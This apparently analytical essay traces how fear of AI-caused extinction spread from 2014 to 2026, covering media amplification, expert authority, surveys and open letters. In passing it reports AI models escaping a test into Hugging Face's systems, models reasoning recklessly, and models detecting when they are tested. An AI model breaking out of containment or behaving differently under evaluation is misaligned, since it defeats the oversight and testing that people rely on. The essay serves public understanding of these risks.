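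Max Tegmark took the message outside the field. In the epilogue to *Life 3.0* (2017), he describes his New Year's resolution for 2014, to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it. At the end of January he visited DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought for about $650 million, and left with a "visceral feeling" that its researchers might really succeed. The next evening he spoke on Skype to Jaan Tallinn, one of its creators. Within an hour Tallinn agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year to the organisation that Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark were planning, which became the Future of Life Institute. Its founders and volunteers met at the couple's house to think of projects, the first of which was the newspaper article that compared AI to an alien visit.

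The article, by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, appeared in the Huffington Post in April 2014 and in The Independent on 1 May. It began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind is copied into a computer. Besides extinction, Hawking and his co-authors discussed weapons that choose their own targets and an economy that might produce "great wealth and great dislocation". They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

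The Independent article named four institutes as exceptions to the general neglect: the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The newspaper's notes about the authors did not mention this, or that Tegmark had just founded the Future of Life Institute. The article was a sincere warning, but also an appeal for a cause its writers were already involved in.

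Editors and readers then altered the message, as the theory would predict. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the article as referring to "small non-profit institutes", but The Independent's version lacks the word "small". The Independent's headline attributed the whole article to Hawking, although Tegmark had "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries", as an interviewer put it in The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*. Hawking was a better symbol than three less famous professors, and Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to amplify a message.

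The article made little difference at first, and The Atlantic reported that it had met with indifference. Three years later, Tegmark wrote that it "helped ignite the public debate". If he was right, the effect was slow.

### The last months of 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told students at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and compared its makers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon. On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, a warning Brockman soon quoted in his 2015 question. In January 2015 Bill Gates said he was worried too, while answering questions on Reddit.

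According to the research firm Emerj, such fears had until then belonged to "niched corners of the net", and Musk's celebrity made them "media-worthy". Journalists soon began to list the same few names together. A report from Oxford in February 2015 prompted an article on the news site of the computer security company Sophos, *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015), which mentioned that Musk and Gates had said similar things. A columnist wrote in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* that Tegmark had been "joined in the headlines" by Gates, Musk and Hawking.

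Kasperson and colleagues observed that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. That is sensible if the sources reached their views separately, but Musk had been reading Bostrom, and Hawking had already signed an article that Tegmark organised. Newspaper readers who saw these four eminent people express concern were largely seeing the same argument repeated.

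The argument also got cruder. It took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and as a result, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, both sides "appeared in caricature", with headlines that predicted either doom or a reprieve from it. Less dramatic warnings got little attention. In January 2015 the British computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt pointed out in The Guardian that a program could do terrible damage at scale without being intelligent, as the Ebola virus does.

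### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute spent much of 2014 preparing a conference for leading AI researchers, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". People who disagreed about how frightened to be might still agree on research worth starting now. Before the conference, Russell and a group of young volunteers collected proposals from around the world, asked researchers to comment on them, and condensed them into a list of priorities for participants to discuss. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

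The open letter from the meeting was mild. It recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", referred readers to the list of priorities and did not mention extinction. Researchers who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it alongside Hawking and Musk, and many did. But some news stories focused on the two celebrities and presented the letter as a plan to save humanity from machines, so it reached the public mostly as another warning.

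Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, as The Verge later reported. That summer the institute announced its first grants, to 37 projects. Tallinn joked after the conference that his own contribution was the best investment he had ever made.

The meeting probably did more for the subject's standing among researchers than all the publicity did. In 2016 a group that included Google and OpenAI researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the issue as a set of engineering problems, and a major machine-learning conference held its first workshop on safety. Many researchers now listened politely but continued with their own work. Others still thought the subject was a waste of time. Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

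### Counting tweets and newspaper articles

Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the theory of social amplification to AI, using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when and why people began to associate it with risk. They found that the risk people had in mind was mostly existential, and that this idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. People less often mentioned other dangers, such as sex robots, which some feminists and some religious conservatives oppose for different reasons. Neri and Cozman attributed the focus on existential risk to the public statements of experts, whom they called the "real movers" of risk perception so far, "instead of actual disasters".

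Earlier accidents in financial markets might have served as warnings about AI. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, and Knight Capital's trading failure followed in August 2012. Few people seem to have taken either as a sign of what AI might do to humanity, perhaps because they already expected people to lose money in markets.

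*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers a longer period. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked which hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or losing control of the machines.

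The newspaper's coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Fear for jobs also increased sharply, while the complaint that AI was making too little progress, which had peaked in 1988, became less common. By 2010–2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most strongly associated with AI, along with "driverless vehicles" and "empathy".

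The rise is based on only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. They also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. It found a similar rise, so the trend was not due only to one newspaper's editors.

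Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed British newspaper articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". The earliest dates from 2007, and Musk's name appears more often from 2015. But in English-language news as a whole, the number of such articles rose markedly only from about 2017, which seems to conflict with the Twitter study. The search term may account for much of the difference. Musk said "existential threat" and Hawking said "the end of the human race", so a search for "existential risk" would miss many reports of what they said in 2014. Neri and Cozman also studied what people meant by AI risk, while Nerlich counted articles. People could have been thinking of extinction by 2015 and still have talked about it far more in 2018.

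None of these studies measured belief. Fast and Horvitz mention a 2015 British poll in which one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity, but no pollster had asked the question regularly before then, so nobody can tell whether opinion had changed.

### Did the experts cause it?

The dates fit Neri and Cozman's explanation, but the two acknowledged that showing how the idea spread would take a network analysis of who passed it on to whom, which they left for a later study. Without one, we know only that prominent people spoke and that discussion of the subject then grew, while several other things were happening.

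Advances in deep learning are the most serious alternative explanation. New York Times coverage of AI had been climbing for about five years before Musk's remark about demons, and Google's purchase of DeepMind showed that a rich company took human-level AI seriously. But the advances helped to cause the warnings, as Tegmark's account of his visit to DeepMind suggests, so the two explanations don't really compete. The advances explain why people were talking about AI better than they explain why people talked about extinction, since better image recognition could just as easily have made them talk about surveillance. There is little data, but the experts probably had more influence over what people feared than over how much they talked about AI.

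*Transcendence* is a weaker candidate, because it had left cinemas months before the change on Twitter and Hollywood had been making films about murderous computers for decades. The film gave newspapers a reason to print the article the week they did.

Musk is harder to classify. His remarks support Neri and Cozman if he counts as an expert, but they are evidence for the power of fame if he was a celebrity investor who happened to be worried. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls commentators like him and Hawking "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Russell, who undoubtedly knew the subject, had spoken first and attracted much less attention.

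The indifference that The Atlantic reported suggests that expert warnings alone were not enough to get the public's attention. In April 2014, Hawking gave his warning jointly with a Nobel laureate and the co-author of the standard AI textbook, and few people took notice. When he said much the same thing alone in December, it made news around the world. Experts had met a similar response in 2012, when Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, helped to set up the Cambridge centre and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

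April and December differed in two notable ways. By December the public had heard Musk's warnings and read reviews of Bostrom's book, so Hawking was adding to a story journalists already knew. He also gave the BBC one frightening sentence, whereas the April article began with a film, went through weapons and jobs, and ended by asking people to think about what they could do. Kasperson and colleagues list both volume and drama among their factors. But the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, by the prestige of the article's four authors, and Kasperson and colleagues themselves left open whether it would ever predict how people respond to a new risk. A network analysis could at least show whether people who followed Musk or Hawking began writing about extinction before everyone else did.

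In 2014 nearly everyone depended on somebody else's description of the danger, but researchers can now also study how people respond to AI failures they have experienced themselves. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) applied the theory to AI hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, using a survey of 811 generative AI users in mainland China.

### Institutes, money and government reports

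Neri and Cozman counted new companies and institutes among the secondary effects, and pointed out that such effects can be good or neutral. But some of the institutes came before the publicity. The Cambridge centre dates from 2012, and Tegmark and his colleagues founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, a month before the article. In these cases the founders produced the publicity, which then brought them money and allies. A second Cambridge centre, on the future of intelligence, followed in late 2015, and Russell opened one at Berkeley in 2016. Reviewing *Life 3.0* in *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose wrote that the concern had more credence than a few years earlier, "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark".

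Governments responded too. Galanos traced the famous commentators' warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate. The subject also reached the British government outside the press, through *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter that Beckstead and Ord (2014) had contributed to the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser.

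In October 2016 a House of Commons committee published a report on robotics and AI, and the White House published one on preparing for the future of AI. The committee called for a standing commission to examine the social, ethical and legal questions. The White House report discussed superintelligence and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. The concern had influenced what officials discussed more than what they decided. They now had to address extinction, and their statements were mostly reassuring.

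A House of Lords committee went further in 2018 and wrote that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". *Artificial Intelligence?*, a response from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room". In the theory's terms, the committee attenuated a signal that the press had amplified.

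The founding of OpenAI may have been the most consequential secondary effect. Musk and other backers announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and the Financial Times described it as a response to worries about AI. Kasperson and colleagues had warned that a public reaction can increase or reduce the danger itself, giving the example of a protest that blocks a road near a waste site and causes another accident. Seven years after its founding, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a race to build more powerful systems.

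## How much a famous scientist's warning proves

Most people who heard the warnings of 2014 couldn't judge the technical argument, so they judged the speaker. That isn't foolish. Patients accept a doctor's word about a lump because they can't examine the cells themselves. Someone who believes an expert's warning about AI is relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument from authority:

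1. The speaker is an expert.
2. The claim lies within the speaker's expertise.
3. Other experts broadly agree.
4. The speaker has no interest that would explain the claim if it were false.
5. So the claim is probably true.

A routine diagnosis satisfies all four premises. If one fails, the claim may still be true, but the speaker's reputation supports it less, and listeners have to look at the reasons.

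### Building a machine and forecasting its effects

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish several kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a neural network. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without doing it. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, most of the specialists who read the answers couldn't tell which was the sociologist. Referred expertise is skill from one field applied in another, as when the manager of one large physics project takes over a different one.

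Anyone who predicts that AI will kill everybody is claiming that machines will become far more capable than people, pursue aims nobody intended, get past whoever tries to stop them and find a way to kill billions. A person who trains neural networks has contributory expertise on the first claim and part of the second. The rest is about computer security, government, biology and war, and nobody has practical experience of human extinction.

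A scientist who understands a technology well can still misjudge its effects. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Programs did become good at reading scans, but radiologists do other work too, hospitals change slowly, and five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists.

### Hawking, Hinton and Bengio

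Stephen Hawking's warning does not meet the second premise, because AI was outside his field. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that people treated Hawking's prophecies with "guru-like gravitas". They still do. His 2014 warning circulated again in September 2026, according to Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*. Hawking's support was some evidence for the argument, since a very able reader had gone through it and found no obvious mistake. But he was unlikely to notice a mistake that only an AI researcher would recognise. His co-author Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, gave readers of their 2014 newspaper article a better reason to take it seriously.

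Hinton satisfies the first premise as well as anyone alive. In May 2023 he left Google after more than ten years to talk freely about dangers he had once played down. Part of his reason was well within his field. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because many copies of a network can share what each has learned.

In October 2026 Hinton told *The Guardian* that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). A month earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected that the figure wasn't based on science or research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. He said people wouldn't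 get in a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning.

Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, but he is right about the number. Such a figure for a car would come from crash records, but superintelligence has no comparable records, so listeners still have to trust Hinton. Hinton is more persuasive when he gives reasons. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he argues that even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals" that give it a reason to get people out of the way. Anyone can examine that argument without knowing what prizes Hinton has won. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument on Edge.

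Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, publicly changed his mind in the same months of 2023. He told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop, and that he felt "lost". This is better evidence than a warning from somebody who has always worried, because it was hard for him to say that his life's work might be dangerous. But he was surprised by the speed of progress. Faster progress means a dangerous machine would arrive sooner, if one is coming, but it doesn't show that the machine would turn on people.

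A scientist's change of mind is also easy to overrate, because reporters write about researchers who became alarmed after seeing ChatGPT and seldom about those who did not. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the same systems as they did and was not alarmed.

### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out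 that his argument was more specific than summaries of it suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), replied 83 minutes later, according to Le Recul's *Démission chez Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

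Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said that the company's more senior employees generally worried more (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

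On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure of 10%, and he called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's account of the exchange leaves out the rest of Hinton's sentence. Hinton added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He also said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with nobody knowing. The same Chinese report credits Hubinger's figure to Coxon, so within three days the figure had been attributed to the better-known person.

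The fourth premise holds fairly well for Coxon. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, though, and he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, although he feared that the race would force it to.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) makes a different complaint in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened while working in the laboratories. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology", and in 2022 he reportedly won a scholarship from a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest future dangers. Goertzel is openly hostile to the movement and admits that he couldn't confirm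 the size of the award. If he is right about the order of events, Coxon's testimony resembles Bengio's less than it first seems, because Coxon may have reached his conclusion before he took the job. Even so, three years in the laboratories could have reassured him, and evidently they didn't.

Hubinger's expertise is more relevant to the claim than Coxon's, since he studies how models come to pursue the wrong aims. His post is unlikely to have pleased his employer, which was about to sell shares to the public. But people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who entered the field for other reasons.

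### Why a junior researcher's post spread

Nick Bostrom had said most of this in 2014, at greater length and with footnotes. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the true audience was smaller, though still very large. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, so rank can't explain the difference.

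Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, says such posts get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears. That explains why people share warnings of extinction in general, but not why they shared this one so much more than Leike's or Bostrom's.

The events of the summer explain this better. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week after OpenAI did. No real event had preceded the warnings in 2014, but by September 2026 readers had one, and Coxon gave them a way to interpret it. He had also given up money to speak, which is easier to understand than an argument about subgoals. Hubinger supplied a number within an hour and a half, and then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anthropic's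 upcoming share sale gave financial reporters a reason to cover all of it.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, and all of them changed at about the same time. Ball suggests the posts may simply have been the last straw after months of unease about AI.

### The eminent sceptics

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the incidents and isn't worried "at all" about extinction. He satisfies the first premise as well as Hinton does. On the fourth premise, he accuses people in AI safety of having an agenda, but he runs a new AI company, AMI Labs, which public alarm could harm. Each side can explain the other's opinion by its interests, but a listener learns very little about machines from such explanations.

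In the June 2023 letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Andrew Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, so he felt obliged to keep an open mind and arranged to talk to people who might explain it. His difficulty is some evidence against the risk, because he is an expert who tried to picture how AI could cause extinction and failed. It is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because people who do see how it could happen have written several books about it.

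Rodney Brooks and Steven Pinker both argued against the AI extinction scenario on Edge, but their qualifications differ. Brooks has built robots for decades, and since 2018 he has published dated predictions about technology and scored them every January, so readers can check how well he forecasts. Pinker is a psychologist, so anyone who discounts Hawking's views on AI because he was a physicist has to discount Pinker's too, except on human minds.

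Melanie Mitchell's reply to the Hugging Face incident depends much less on her reputation. She points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that anyone paying attention could have switched it off. LeCun agrees, saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, in containers that were "leaky and horribly designed".

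Security specialists have the most relevant contributory expertise, and they don't fully support either side. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as security failures that better practice could reduce. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and said that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, because existing defences assume human attackers who need sleep, not ten thousand cooperating agents that don't. Anthropic itself first described its incidents as mainly operational failures. Poor containment did let the agents out, but it doesn't explain why they left, and in September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic put more emphasis on its models' own reckless reasoning.

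### Do insiders know more?

Ball (2026) makes the general case against trusting people in the industry in a second essay, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but objects that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, and Ball remarks that he could have made up that story himself with no inside knowledge. He adds that the same credulity helps optimists such as Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about ten years astonishes people who develop drugs.

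One reply is that insiders see evidence the rest of us lack. They use models months before release and know how quickly one version improves on the last. Coxon told Mills that models that detect when people are testing them are "just a daily fact" of the work. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also claimed that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, executives are more worried than their public statements suggest.

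This reply is reasonable on the pace of progress but weaker on extinction. The evidence Coxon cited was already public, so outsiders could weigh it as well as he could. People's private fears show that they are sincere, which Ball never disputed.

Ball goes further and says in his subheading that industry work makes people less reliable commentators. He supports this with a few bad predictions by insiders, but he doesn't compare them with anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute made such a comparison in a 2022 tournament. Its AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38%. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts for a long time, but the institute has scored others. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International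 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold, so both groups were badly wrong, but the experts were somewhat less wrong. That counts against Ball's claim where capabilities are concerned. It's doubtful that the result carries over to forecasts of human extinction, because so much of such a forecast isn't about AI.

### What surveys of experts found

Surveys can test the third premise, that experts broadly agree. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines within thirty years, and put the chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

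Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

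Ng's letter cites the Stanford researcher Chris Manning, who says that a quiet majority of the AI community does not share the fears of the loud minority. The survey partly supports him, since the typical estimate of the chance of a permanent catastrophe was low. But at least half of those who answered that question put the chance at 5% or more, which is far from LeCun's view.

Comparing the published figures is harder than it looks, because they describe different outcomes over different periods.

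| Who | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's respondents, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same survey, another question | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | Extinction or nearly so, from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | 10% to 20% |
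| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown | 70% |
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | None stated | Below 0.01% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 100-year figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the figures for LeCun and for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Klainerman (2026) gives Irving's and Williams's in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Hubinger is much further from the typical researcher than a direct comparison of the numbers would imply, in which his is about twice the survey's median, because he allowed only ten years, while Grace's respondents had no time limit and could count disempowerment as well as death. The CBS News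 headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out the ten-year limit.

Opinion may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But the question was about policy, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want to slow development to protect jobs or security.

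For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control and switch off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

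Many of these experts did not know the arguments they were judging. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Omohundro's argument about subgoals, or knew only the name. The people who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

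Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That fits Collins and Evans, because someone can be excellent at building networks and have little experience of the debate about controlling them. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is modest (-0.23), and people's views could be affecting what they know, since those who find the subject alarming are more likely to read about it. Most of Field's safety researchers also came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others.

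Field also tried to change the experts' minds. He gave each of them one of four short texts, including Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" and Bill Joy's essay from 2000, and asked for their opinions again. They rated Russell's text the most convincing. Their concern rose slightly, but with only 87 people still taking part, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

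## What open letters and joint statements show

The signatures on an open letter are a different kind of evidence from the surveys by Grace and Field, even when the same experts appear in both. Survey researchers ask everyone in a sample the same questions and count both agreement and disagreement, whereas the organisers of an open letter choose a position first and then look for people willing to sign it.

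A joint statement is a short text, such as an open letter, whose influence comes mainly from who signed it. A petition relies on the number of signatures, and a consensus report relies on the work that went into it. For the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, about a hundred experts summarise the research on AI risks and record where they disagree, in a document of hundreds of pages. The categories overlap in practice. The Future of Life Institute privately collected hundreds of researchers' names for its best-known letter, then let anyone sign online.

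### Four texts

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, and whether they should automate every job and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

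Counts of the other signatures vary. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by 31 March. Researchers who interviewed signatories that spring reported over 50,000, but the institute's page shows 31,810. Pranksters had signed as Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify new names, which may explain some of the difference.

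No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter was published. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) quoted AI companies on the risks of their own technology and cited polls showing widespread concern.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a global priority, like dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Within five months the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had quoted the statement, and pollsters later asked the public about it.

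The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the first 50,000 or so signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The total has since passed 134,000, but no government has imposed the ban.

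"Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Only employees of AI companies could sign, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The list had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and by 2 August the number of signatories had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

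### What organisers give up to get signatures

Every claim in a draft gives somebody a reason not to sign. Organisers who want more signatories, or more famous ones, therefore remove claims or make them vaguer, and signing then commits people to less. The 2023 statement called for "mitigating" the risk of extinction from AI, which could mean funding a few research posts or closing every AI laboratory in the world, so Sam Altman could sign it alongside people who wanted to shut down his company.

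| | Length | What it asks for | From whom | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 500 words | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | Laboratories, then governments | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Priority for reducing the risk | Nobody in particular | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it | Nobody in particular | None |
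| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 160 words | Tools for slowing development later | The US government | Amodei |

Who signs a statement depends less on its length than on what it demands. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, which didn't require them to change anything they were doing, but not the almost equally short Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban.

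In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, thought the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" could not have made the letter stronger without losing signatories. They had asked only for preparations, so people who considered a slowdown premature could still sign. They wrote "pace" rather than "pause" or "slowdown", and they did not spell out the danger of extinction.

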